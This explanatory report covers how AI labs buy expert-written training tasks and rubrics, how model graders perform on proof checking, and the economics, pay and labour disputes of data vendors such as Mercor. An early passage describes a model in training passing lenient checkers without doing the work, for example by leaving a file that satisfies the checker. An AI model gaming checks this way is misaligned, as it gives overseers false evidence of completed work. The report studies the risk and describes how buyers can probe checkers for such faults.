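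When the task ends, the checker examines the state of the system. For a simpler task, such as entering invoices into an expense system, it can compare the amounts and dates with the correct ones. Someone still has to decide which end states count as success. A checker that looks only for a sent email will pass an email that went to the wrong person or lacked its attachment. No database records whether the Shanghai trip suits the boss, so that part needs a rubric.

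Lenient checkers are more dangerous in training than in testing, because the model learns from whatever passes. Suppose a model attempts a task 128 times. It completes the task properly in two attempts, and in another two it passes without doing the work, by leaving a file that satisfies the checker. Half of the successes it learns from are then false. If the trick is easier than the task, the false share of successes will probably grow as training continues.

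A buyer can look for such faults without redoing the task. One employee tries to pass the checker without doing the work, for example by submitting an empty workbook or copying the input. An expert then completes the task in an unusual but legitimate way to see whether the checker accepts it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished physics research problems, uses numerical answers so that they can be checked reliably. Many of the answers were originally formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways, and using an AI model to compare them with the official answers would have added another source of error. Chandra and colleagues instead gave every quantity a specific value, so that the answer became a number that was hard to guess. One problem originally asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light in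 a solid. The final version also gives the particle's mass and speed and the properties of the material, and asks for the rate in a stated unit.

Even so, an automatic review after the final runs found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, and the answer key had to allow for several readings. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also warns that a matching number doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is valid. This may not matter much if the lab only wants correct answers, but it matters a good deal if the lab will train a model to imitate the reasoning.

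### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 *TheoPhysEval* problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Its score was lower at first, but when the organisers asked the physicists who had contributed the problems to check its apparent mistakes, the physicists found subtle errors in several of their own solutions. In each of those cases, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. The physicists were specialists working on problems from their own research, so vendors' answer keys in similar fields very likely contain such errors too.

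A strong model is therefore useful for checking official answers. A buyer can run it on every task and have an expert review the tasks where its answer differs from the official one. At $3 each, 5,000 tasks would cost $15,000, far less than having experts solve them all again. The expert still has to decide which answer is right. The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the official solution relied on some play with the wording.

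This method finds an error only when the model and the author disagree. Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same errors. One *TheoPhysEval* problem adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four. With web access, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek's model all calculated lengths where the problem required areas. A buyer who trusted this majority would have rejected a correct official answer. Some of the physicists had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so their official answers weren't fully independent of the models' answers.

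### How well models mark reasoning

When there is no number to compare, a model has to read the work and judge it. The best measurements of how well models do this come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is valid. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that three leading models had written to 80 recent olympiad problems. To test whether models could replace expert markers, the researchers first had to pay the vendor Turing for mathematicians to mark each of the 1,860 steps. The mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, rested on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification. The marking took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, and Turing put the marks through three rounds of review.

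The mathematicians found 780 of the steps wrong. Of the 29 models that marked the same steps, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Its accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong steps, was 86.5 percent, but it fell to 70.6 percent when the model had to name the first error in a solution or confirm that there was none. Weaker models approved almost every step. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released earlier the same year, accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only about 14 percent of the wrong ones. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human marker objected to the step, but the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B approved it.

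Newer models still had trouble in July 2026. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, asked them to judge 888 AI-written proofs at university level that experts had already marked:

| Model | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 percent | 73.3 percent |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 percent | 70.6 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 percent | 49.0 percent |
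| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 percent | 37.9 percent |

These figures measure only whether the verdict was correct. Models sometimes rejected a flawed proof for a wrong or incomplete reason, and counting those cases as failures lowers GPT-5.5's figure from 73.3 to 55.1 percent. But Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller model had given inconsistent verdicts, so ordinary deliveries should be easier to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

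A grader with such scores can still save a buyer a lot of work. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 delivered items are wrong and that GPT-5.5 does as well on them as in the table. It would flag about 15 of the 20 errors and about 207 sound items, so an expert would have to read 222 items instead of 1,000, but would not see the other five errors. Claude Opus 4.8 would flag only about 43 items and miss 12 of the errors. With either model, an expert has to settle the flagged items, and the buyer has to check another random sample, drawn from the items the grader passed, to estimate how many errors it missed.

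### Bias and shared mistakes

Model graders may also favour work that resembles their own. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9 percent of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1 percent of those in GPT-5's. Gemini may prefer its own style, or GPT-5's steps may have been harder to follow. Gemini also had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, which suggests a blind spot, though some of those errors were probably subtle, since GPT-5 had the most trouble with them too. A lab that uses a version of the model being trained as the grader should expect both problems, and training will then reward misconceptions that the two models share.

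The wording of the instructions also makes a large difference. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on competition proofs and found a best average accuracy of 87.7 percent. A stricter prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 percent. When graders accepted flawed proofs, it was often because they had repeated the faulty reasoning or had supplied a missing argument themselves without marking the gap as an error. The second tendency also turned a wrong factorisation into a valid Lean proof. One of the researchers' better prompts makes use of it by asking the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

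Running the same grader several times helps only if the verdicts are combined in certain ways. Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote of up to 16 quick runs of a small model and found no real improvement over a single run, presumably because most runs missed the same errors. Letting the model reason for longer did help. Kong and colleagues instead accepted a proof only if all eight runs accepted it, which catches more errors but also rejects more sound proofs. Their grader did much better than GPT-5.5 on a separate set of proofs, but they had trained it on about 2,000 proofs marked by experts.

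All these studies concern mathematics, where experts mostly agree. Graders are unlikely to be more accurate on a buyout model or a legal brief, where experts can disagree, as Handshake's bankers did about the flaws.

### Will better models end the need for vendors?

The case for having AI models do the checking is stronger than it was a year ago. AI graders have improved quickly, and in *Hard2Verify* the three models that had written the solutions were generally better at marking steps than at writing correct ones. A model that beats specialists at their own calculations, as GPT-6 Astra did, can probably check most of the routine calculations in a delivery. A lab with such a model needs to buy much less marking.

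But labs mostly order tasks that their current model can't do reliably, and the model is also least reliable at marking those tasks. As models improve and overtake more experts, the tasks they can't do get harder and fewer people can write them. Better reasoning also doesn't reveal what a particular kind of client expects if nobody has written that down. So far, better models haven't reduced demand. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that develop foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information.

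With automatic marking, labs need experts to write tasks and marking criteria rather than to mark every attempt. If an expert took an hour to mark each attempt at a task, 128 attempts would take 128 hours. Writing a rubric takes around ten hours, and a model grader can then apply it to every attempt. But one bad criterion affects all 128 scores, so the rubric and the grader deserve more careful checking than any single answer.

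Writing good tasks is hard even for leading researchers. Chandra and colleagues needed problems that were relevant to current research, had answers that were easy to verify but hard to guess, and had no published solution. There were plenty of these in quantum field theory, but they were harder to construct in some other fields. Contributors often started from one of their own recent papers and changed the problem enough to make the answer new. The organisers found that models weren't much help in choosing problems. When asked to suggest new ones, the models focused on details that a physicist might find uninteresting.

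Vendors have followed this shift. On 9 July 2026 Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback in certain areas, which would threaten Mercor because it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. An environment is also expensive to build but can earn money more than once. A Mercor vice-president told 虎嗅网 that some datasets go to a single lab, while others go to several under agreed terms, which spreads the cost of experts, software and review.

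Mercor says human experts still can't be replaced in complex, high-risk fields such as law. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the evidence from mathematics mostly supports it. A lab could have its own engineers build the simulated law firm and let a model do most of the marking, but it would still need lawyers to decide what the firm's clients should receive.

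## When is it cheaper to build a data team than to hire a vendor?

At Mercor's average prices, a lab saves money by employing its own experts only if it can keep them busy for more than about two thirds of the hours it pays for. Hiring freelancers directly probably saves money only for a lab that needs several hundred thousand hours of work a year. Besides paying the hourly price, a lab that uses a vendor has to explain what it wants, check whether it got it, and let the vendor learn something about its plans.

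### Deciding what the experts do next

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies employ people, rather than buying every piece of work on the open market, because using the market has its own costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employee signs one contract and agrees to follow directions within limits. This is most useful when the buyer can't yet say what it will want. Coase pointed out that a supplier may not care which of several things it does, while the buyer cares a lot but won't know until later which one it needs.

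Labs often learn what data they need only after work has begun. Suppose a lab orders 2,000 tax tasks at a fixed price each, and after the first 200 it finds that its model can already solve most of them. It now wants longer tasks with contradictory documents, but the vendor set its price for short ones. The two sides have to renegotiate while the experts wait or keep writing tasks nobody needs. A lab with its own tax lawyers can change their instructions the same afternoon. A lab can get nearly the same flexibility from a vendor by buying hours instead of finished tasks. Coase saw the difference between a firm and a market purchase as a matter of how much the buyer directs the work, with no sharp line between the two.

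He also explained why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Each additional activity tends to cost more to manage, and managers make more mistakes, particularly when the activities differ. A firm stops growing when doing one more activity itself would cost as much as buying it from another firm. A lab that manages 50 mathematicians well may manage cardiologists and patent lawyers badly, since each profession needs its own entrance tests, pay rates and reviewers.

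Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, made the comparison more precise by looking at how often the buyer needs something, how uncertain the circumstances are, and how much the supplier has to invest in things useful only to that buyer. He thought the last was probably the most important. After such an investment, the supplier can't use it to serve others, the buyer can't quickly find a replacement, and they may haggle over every change. Williamson expected firms to bring this kind of work in-house when they need it regularly.

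The investment may be know-how. Williamson repeats an account of a light-bulb machine imported into Hungary that failed for a year to produce a flawless bulb, although an identical machine was working in Germany. A cardiologist's knowledge of the heart is useful to every lab and hospital, so it gives a lab no special reason to employ her. But what she learns about one lab's scoring rules, software and model is worth little elsewhere. If she spends 40 hours learning these and then does 80 hours of useful work, a third of her paid time has gone into training. If she stays for 1,000 useful hours, training takes up only about 4 percent. A lab that needs the same kind of work all year therefore loses a lot of paid time to training when a vendor keeps sending new people.

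Williamson's argument favours in-house work when the lab doesn't know what good tasks will look like, because contracts then have more gaps. But a vendor has the advantage when the lab doesn't know which profession it will need next quarter, because the vendor can assign idle tax lawyers to other customers. Suppose a lab needs 20 tax lawyers in half of all months and none in the others. If it employs 20, they are busy half the time. A vendor with 16 such customers, whose needs vary independently, could fill every order in about nine months out of ten with 200 lawyers, who would be busy about 78 percent of the time.

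Williamson says this saving requires customers' demands to be uncorrelated, but here they may well be correlated. If all 16 labs are working on tax products at once, the vendor needs 320 lawyers in the busy months and none in the quiet ones. Vendors mostly avoid paying idle lawyers by using freelancers.

### Paying for quality that the buyer can't see

A vendor usually knows better than the lab how carefully its experts worked. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how such a difference in knowledge can shrink a market. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones (lemons), so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and in the worst case nobody trades at all.

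The same could happen with tax tasks. Suppose a careful task is worth $2,000 to a lab and costs a vendor $1,500 to make, while a careless one is worth $200 and costs $300. If half of all tasks are careless and the lab can't tell which, it will pay at most the average value, $1,100. Careful vendors lose money at that price and leave. Once the lab realises that only careless tasks remain, it offers $200, so the careless vendors leave too. The lab and the careful vendors would both have gained from trading at, say, $1,700.

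Since the data business is growing fast, something must be holding this process back. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A vendor can promise to redo faulty tasks for free. A brand name lets customers retaliate by buying less in future, which is a serious threat to a vendor with only a few large customers. Licences help less, because a medical licence shows that somebody is a doctor but not that she spent ten hours on a rubric.

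*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes between goods that buyers can inspect beforehand, such as clothes, and goods whose quality they discover afterwards, such as wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, by Darby and Karni (1973), added credence goods, such as car repairs, where even afterwards the customer may not know whether the work was necessary. Expert data are somewhere between wine and car repairs, because a trial training run gives the lab some evidence of their quality, but often not much.

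*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways sellers of credence goods can cheat. They can provide too little, provide more than the customer needs, or charge for work they didn't do. A data vendor could skip the second review of a difficult task, supply professors where graduate students would do, or bill ten hours for a rubric that a chatbot wrote. In the paper's model, sellers behave honestly if customers can verify what the seller did or hold the seller liable for a bad result. This result requires that customers have similar needs and that it is expensive to get the diagnosis and the repair from different sellers. Working files and time records help a lab verify what it paid for, but they don't show whether the work required professors.

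Customers who know the field are harder to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Even one experienced banker on a lab's staff could save it a lot of money. Another remedy is to separate advice from sales, as many countries do with doctors and pharmacies. Mercor sells both model evaluations and training data, so a customer that buys both lets the same company find the model's weaknesses and sell the data to fix them.

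Paying experts per item rewards them for skipping checks. If a vendor pays $1,000 for a rubric that takes ten hours to write properly, an expert who doesn't check whether the criteria allow other valid solutions, and so finishes in six hours, earns $167 an hour instead of $100. The buyer can easily count the rubrics but can't easily see that the check is missing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a fixed wage can be best here, even when the employer can measure output well. Rewarding one duty draws time away from the others, so an employer should pay less for quantity when quality is harder to measure.

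The difficulty of measuring some work is also a reason to employ people. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to evidence that electronics companies tend to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents when some aspects of the selling are hard to measure. They also note that a magazine may pay freelancers by the word and its own reporters a fixed wage.

Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but gives experts a reason to work slowly, so employers need other tools as well. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay towards the many non-financial tools that firms use. One such tool, in the 1991 paper, is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. A lab could pay one group per item to collect and format source files, and another by the hour to write the criteria.

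### Revealing what the model can't do

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the paradox that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Data vendors face this problem when they show samples. Labs face a related one, because they can't order the right data without telling the vendor what their model does badly. An order for 3,000 tasks about insurance claims also suggests what product the lab is planning.

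The vendor may also be working for the lab's competitors. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Contracts can forbid the vendor to pass anything on, but Arrow thought that legal protection could only be partial, since using information productively reveals some of it and people take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In-house work isn't completely safe either, because an employed banker may leave for a rival and a freelancer may work for two labs in the same week.

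A lab can roughly estimate how much it stands to lose from leaks when it outsources. If a leak would cost it $10 million and outsourcing a project raises the chance of one by five percentage points, the expected loss is $500,000, or $50 an hour on a 10,000-hour project. That equals Mercor's average markup on an expert who earns $100 an hour. For routine tasks that every lab is already buying, the expected loss would be close to zero. A lab can also reduce the risk by buying only experts' hours and keeping the tasks on its own computers. The vendor would then learn that the lab wants insurance specialists, but not which insurance claims its model gets wrong.

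### What an hour costs

About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, so an expert who earns $100 an hour costs a lab about $150 on average, though individual contracts surely differ. If the lab employs the same expert at the same wage, it also pays for hours when there is no suitable work. An expert who is busy 60 percent of the time costs $100 / 0.6, or $167 per useful hour. The two options cost the same when the expert is busy 67 percent of the time. This break-even point equals the share of revenue that the vendor passes on to its experts, so it does not depend on the wage.

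The share of their paid time that experts spend working depends mainly on how long the lab needs them. Suppose a project keeps a team of lawyers busy 90 percent of the time, and the lab then pays them for two idle months before it finds them other work or lets them go. If the project lasts four months, they are busy for 60 percent of their paid time, and the vendor is cheaper. If it lasts two years, they are busy for 83 percent, and a useful hour costs $120.

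Those figures leave out overheads. If payroll taxes, insurance, equipment and managers add 25 percent to the wage, which is a modest assumption, the break-even point rises from 67 to 83 percent. The two-year project then costs about $150 per useful hour, the same as the vendor charges. Five weeks of holiday and sick leave a year alone take up almost a tenth of paid time, so the useful share can't rise far above break-even. Employing experts full time is therefore unlikely to save much money at Mercor's present margin.

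Hiring freelancers directly looks better, because the lab pays only for hours worked and saves the $50 markup on each. But it needs its own staff to find, test, pay and supervise them. If this team costs $20 million a year, also an assumption, the lab breaks even at $20 million / $50, or 400,000 hours a year. That is about what 200 full-time employees work in a year, and enough for 7,000 tasks like those of Handshake's bankers or 40,000 ten-hour rubrics. The largest labs could reach this number, given how many rubrics labs order for a single training run.

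But the hours also have to be concentrated in a few fields, as Coase's argument about dissimilar activities suggests. If the $20 million covers recruiting in 40 professions at equal cost, each profession costs $500,000, and the lab needs 10,000 hours of work in it to break even. A lab might need that many hours from programmers every month but never from cardiologists, so it would be cheaper to recruit the programmers itself and use a vendor for the cardiologists.

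Both break-even points depend on the vendor's margin. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27 percent in 2025 and 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. The company expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost and the higher margins applied to ordinary expert hours, the comparison would change as follows:

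| Gross margin | Price of a $100 expert | Share of time an employee must be busy | Hours a $20 million recruiting team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 percent (2025) | $137 | 73 percent | 541,000 |
| 33 percent (second quarter of 2026) | $149 | 67 percent | 406,000 |
| 46 percent (forecast for 2027) | $185 | 54 percent | 235,000 |
| 56 percent (forecast for 2030) | $227 | 44 percent | 157,000 |

Mercor expects part of the increase to come from growth and a different mix of business, so the price of an ordinary hour may rise much less than the table implies. Selling training environments, for example, could raise its margin without making experts more expensive. But if Mercor charged $227 an hour for an expert paid $100, its largest customers would have good reason to recruit experts themselves.

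### Adding the cost of checking

The lab also has to check what it buys. Suppose it orders 5,000 rubrics that take ten hours each. At $150 an hour, they cost $7.5 million. With the same 2 percent error limit and 95 percent confidence as before, the lab has to check 149 of them. If each check takes an employed expert five hours, at $167 per useful hour, checking the sample costs about $124,000, which adds only $2.50 to the price of each hour bought.

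Small orders cost much more to check per rubric. For an order of 200 rubrics, which costs $300,000, the lab would have to check 105 to reach the same confidence. Checking them costs about $88,000 and raises the effective price from $150 to $194 an hour. The lab can't avoid this by building a recruiting team, which would save only $100,000 in markups on the order's 2,000 hours of work. It could accept less certainty, or combine several small orders into one delivery if the same experts produced them under the same rules.

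Williamson also suggests that a buyer who makes specialised purchases only occasionally can let an independent expert judge the work and settle disputes, as architects do under some building contracts. A retired tax partner could do this for a lab and a vendor, as long as both trust the expert and the vendor doesn't choose the expert alone.

In-house work needs checking too, because employees also misread instructions and rely on outdated rules. But a lab can look at its own team's drafts on the first day and correct a misunderstanding before it affects 5,000 rubrics. With a vendor, it can do this only if the contract gives it access to unfinished work. A lab could also employ one or two specialists to check the work and still buy nearly all of the production, because the 149 checks in the large order take 745 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for the rubrics themselves.

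### Mercor's middle way

Mercor makes a similar comparison in an undated pitch to potential customers. It describes full outsourcing as slow, because customers have to negotiate a price per task and pass feedback through the vendor. It also warns that many vendors have leaked data, and that vendors may hide how long the work took and who did it to keep their costs down. Mercor says in-house teams have high fixed costs and must constantly find, test, manage and dismiss contractors, which research teams are not good at. Even so, it writes that building data collection in-house "increasingly makes sense", to improve models and to protect data.

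Mercor's proposed compromise is called "Open Box", as opposed to the "Black Box" of ordinary vendors. Mercor finds experts from a pool of more than 300,000 people and shows the customer their profiles before work starts. The customer pays by the hour and can use its own platform, so it keeps control of the data. Mercor helps set up the workflow and quality checks, tracks each person's performance, and replaces people within hours or days. Its fee is a flat percentage of the experts' pay.

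Mercor has a stake in this comparison because it competes with both of the alternatives it criticises. Its warning about leaks also applies to Mercor, which had a security incident in March 2026 that led Meta to suspend work with it. But the design does address several problems that economists have described. Paying by the hour lets the lab change the instructions without a new contract, as Coase would advise, and removes the pressure to rush that comes with payment per item. The profiles help with Akerlof's problem, though they show who the experts are, not how carefully they work.

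Mercor's percentage fee creates a new problem because it rises with the cost of the work. Arrow discussed military contracts in which the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee, because the costs are too uncertain for the supplier to bear the risk. He noted that these contracts are notorious for wasting resources, although the fee he described was usually a fixed sum. If Mercor charged 50 percent, which would mean passing on two thirds of its revenue, it would earn $5 million on a project with $10 million in pay, and $6 million if the experts took a fifth longer. The lab would pay $3 million more for the same work, so it needs somebody who knows how long a good rubric should take.

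## Why are domain experts hard to recruit and manage?

A lab can easily find one good cardiologist, but it may need fifty within a week, all applying the same standard, and may want the best of them back two months later. Labs cause much of the difficulty themselves, because they keep changing which professions they ask for and often stop projects without notice. Most of the rest is ordinary staffing work done unusually fast, but turning professional judgement into criteria that somebody else can apply takes a special skill.

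### Finding people within days

Vendors advertise constantly and pay people to bring in others. Mercor's $250 referral bonus has helped fill LinkedIn with its job posts, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, found the company there. She was working on her first tasks two weeks after her interview, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. People already registered with a vendor can start much sooner. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for *你可能會是下個目標* (2026). One of them, a former journalist he calls Katya, received her second offer from Mercor at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later.

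Vendors therefore advertise the size of their networks, but they count different things. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Mercor also says it pays experts $4 million a day, which would be 80 cents a day for each of five million people. The research firm Sacra counts 300,000 people in Mercor's talent pool, with more than 100,000 hired to date and more than 30,000 active each week. If those 30,000 shared the payments, each would receive about $930 a week, or eight hours' pay at Mercor's average rate. Most of the five million have presumably signed up without ever working.

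Even if a network really has five million members, it may not help a lab much in a narrow field. If one in 50,000 members is a paediatric cardiologist, the network has 100 of them. If one in ten of those replies and has time this week, the lab gets ten.

### What experts earn

Mercor's page for experts gives average pay of $111 an hour, and Foody has put it at about $125, according to Dagens PS, a Swedish business site. The table combines the figures Dagens PS took from Mercor's adverts with others from Mint and Infobae.

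| Work | Advertised hourly pay | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor |
| Finance experts | $60–180 | Mercor |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor |
| Poets | up to $150 | Mercor |
| Doctors in the United States | up to $180 | Outlier |
| Swahili speakers in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Outlier |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Outlier |

The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to figures Mercor itself compiled from job sites. A few people earn far more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

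Real pay on these platforms can be much lower than advertised. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, R, who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier while at university, at an advertised $50 an hour. Half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25, and he earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, some Outlier workers estimated that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

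Foody says demand from labs is three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in saying so, since a shortage helps justify Mercor's prices and the $20 billion valuation at which it raised money in November 2026. Many workers describe a shortage of work. Victoria, a communications freelancer interviewed by the Turkish news site Bianet, went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, after the workforce on her project tripled. Both accounts can be true, because a communications freelancer can't do work that requires a radiologist.

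### Screening applicants

Mercor's screening starts with a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI model, according to Contrary Research. When Kozak described one of her cases, the interviewer asked her to say more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would have. Such questions can expose someone who has never done the job. Bianet reports that AI interviewers also assess a candidate's pace, enunciation and number of "ums", which have little to do with whether a doctor can write a sound treatment plan.

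Mercor says it accepts only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, but this rate may overstate how selective it is. An AI interview costs so little that a vendor has no reason to limit the number of applicants. The rate may also count applications rather than people. Katya applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three. If each application has a 2 percent chance of success, a person who applies 20 times has a one in three chance of getting at least one job.

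A low acceptance rate also doesn't show that the accepted people are good. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the interview passes 12 of them and 1 percent of the others. The vendor then accepts about 2 percent of applicants, or 22 people, and ten of them are unsuitable. A paid trial task reviewed by another expert would catch many of those ten, but it takes days rather than minutes.

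### Teaching a common standard

Accepted experts have to learn the project's rules, often while hundreds of others are already at work. R's training at Outlier was two unpaid hours of onboarding and an hour-long webinar. Teaching the rules is much harder on large projects, and Mercor's can exceed 5,000 contractors. If each contractor needs one half-hour conversation about a disputed rule, the conversations take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one reviewer. A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads had to queue on a round-the-clock Zoom call to discuss a task.

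Lawyers, designers and scientists complained to Dzieza that Mercor's managers, many of them in their twenties, gave contradictory instructions. Chris, a television producer, said that a contractor who asks for guidance may get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment". If 500 experts each use their own judgment, the lab gets work done to inconsistent standards.

### Turning judgement into a rubric

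Writing a rubric takes a different skill from practising a profession. One advert that Dzieza found sought experts in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain it in clear, logical language, which many funny people can't do.

Vendors first decide what to cover. For consulting, Foody said in *Feeding the machine*, a vendor would list the industries consultants serve, then the kinds of consulting in each, then the reports and analyses each kind produces.

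An expert then has to write criteria for each task. Kozak's 40-person team at Mercor writes tasks about fictional cases. In one, the model has to write a developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan, using interviews with the pupil and a parent, school records and a medical report. Suppose a draft blames the pupil's falling marks on a learning disorder, and an experienced social worker immediately feels that this is wrong. She has to work out why before she can write a criterion. Perhaps the mother mentioned that the family had moved three times that year.

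"Shows insight into the family" would be a poor criterion, because two graders would apply it differently. "Links the falling marks to the moves mentioned by the mother" is easier to apply, but a good draft that used the school records as its source for the moves would fail it. The social worker has to reword the criterion and test it on several good and bad drafts. People who have supervised trainees may well do this better than more eminent colleagues, because they are used to explaining what is wrong with someone's work.

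### Catching careless or dishonest work

Vendors monitor their contractors closely. Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second. Mercor can deduct time the program classes as unproductive. The company told Mint that the software also deters contractors from using AI to do the work, and that it has caught some doing so.

Outlier goes further, according to complaints that the privacy group noyb filed in four EU countries in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* describes up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and repeated identity checks by video. Scale AI called the claims inaccurate in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said it uses standard tools to prevent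 fraud, and that contributors choose whether to turn on a separate tool that records screen activity on certain projects.

Keystroke records can show that someone pasted in a finished answer, but not that they retyped one from a phone. They can also make a lawyer who spends ten minutes thinking about a clause look idle. False accusations can cost workers money. Dagens PS reports that one worker, who denied cheating, wrote on a review site that a platform had closed their account while owing them $3,000.

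Bonuses can undo the effect of this monitoring. Outlier has offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews by DiPLab, a research collective in Paris. A contractor who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task.

### Why projects stop and start

Experts can lose work or pay when a lab changes its order partway through. People across the industry described the same pattern to Dzieza. A lab asks a vendor for chemists, and after each batch the vendor pauses the project while the lab checks how the data affect its model. If the next batch takes longer to make than the vendor's price allows, the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster. The lab may then ask only for organic chemists, or move to another vendor. A senior employee of a large vendor said that labs give vendors little notice, sometimes because they are comparing offers.

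These changes also harm the data. One retail expert had to write requests for inventory dashboards that the model would fail to build. Mercor cut her target time from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer, and used another chatbot to make the text sound more human. With more time, she might have written the requests herself.

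Chris also began switching the clock off, but to work for free when a task ran over its target. He had seen people disappear from the project after admitting they were late. This makes the vendor's time records wrong. If a good rubric takes ten hours and the target is seven, frightened experts will record seven, and the vendor will conclude seven is enough. A lab that pays by the hour sees the same records and may press for a target of six next time.

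Cancelling projects also wastes training. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined, then cancelled it. In November 2025 it ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged videos for $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job under a new name for $16 an hour. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can stop at any time and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

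The people with the best alternatives are likely to leave first when this happens, as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market. The arrangement suits people who don't depend on it, such as Kozak, who has kept her school job and earns as much from 20 hours a week for Mercor as from 40 at the school.

### The lawsuits over employment status

Vendors can keep thousands of people waiting because they treat them as independent contractors, to whom they owe no overtime, paid leave or sick pay. Workers have challenged this in several lawsuits, and California's law favours them. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* explains that the law presumes a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business in the same trade. King & Siegel represents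 employees, so it has an interest in encouraging such claims.

Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that it took screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million but denied breaking the law. About a third of this may go to lawyers. The judge had not given the settlement final approval by 17 November 2026, according to Infobae.

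A similar suit against Surge AI alleges unpaid training and nearly impossible time limits (Los Angeles Times, *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*, 2025). Mercor faces several suits. In one, filed in Texas in May 2026, the plaintiff alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 people (Koo, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, 2026). Mercor asked the judge to send that case to arbitration. The judge ruled on the request on 12 November, but the text of the ruling was still unpublished on 16 November.

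Federal regulators have been less active. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*.

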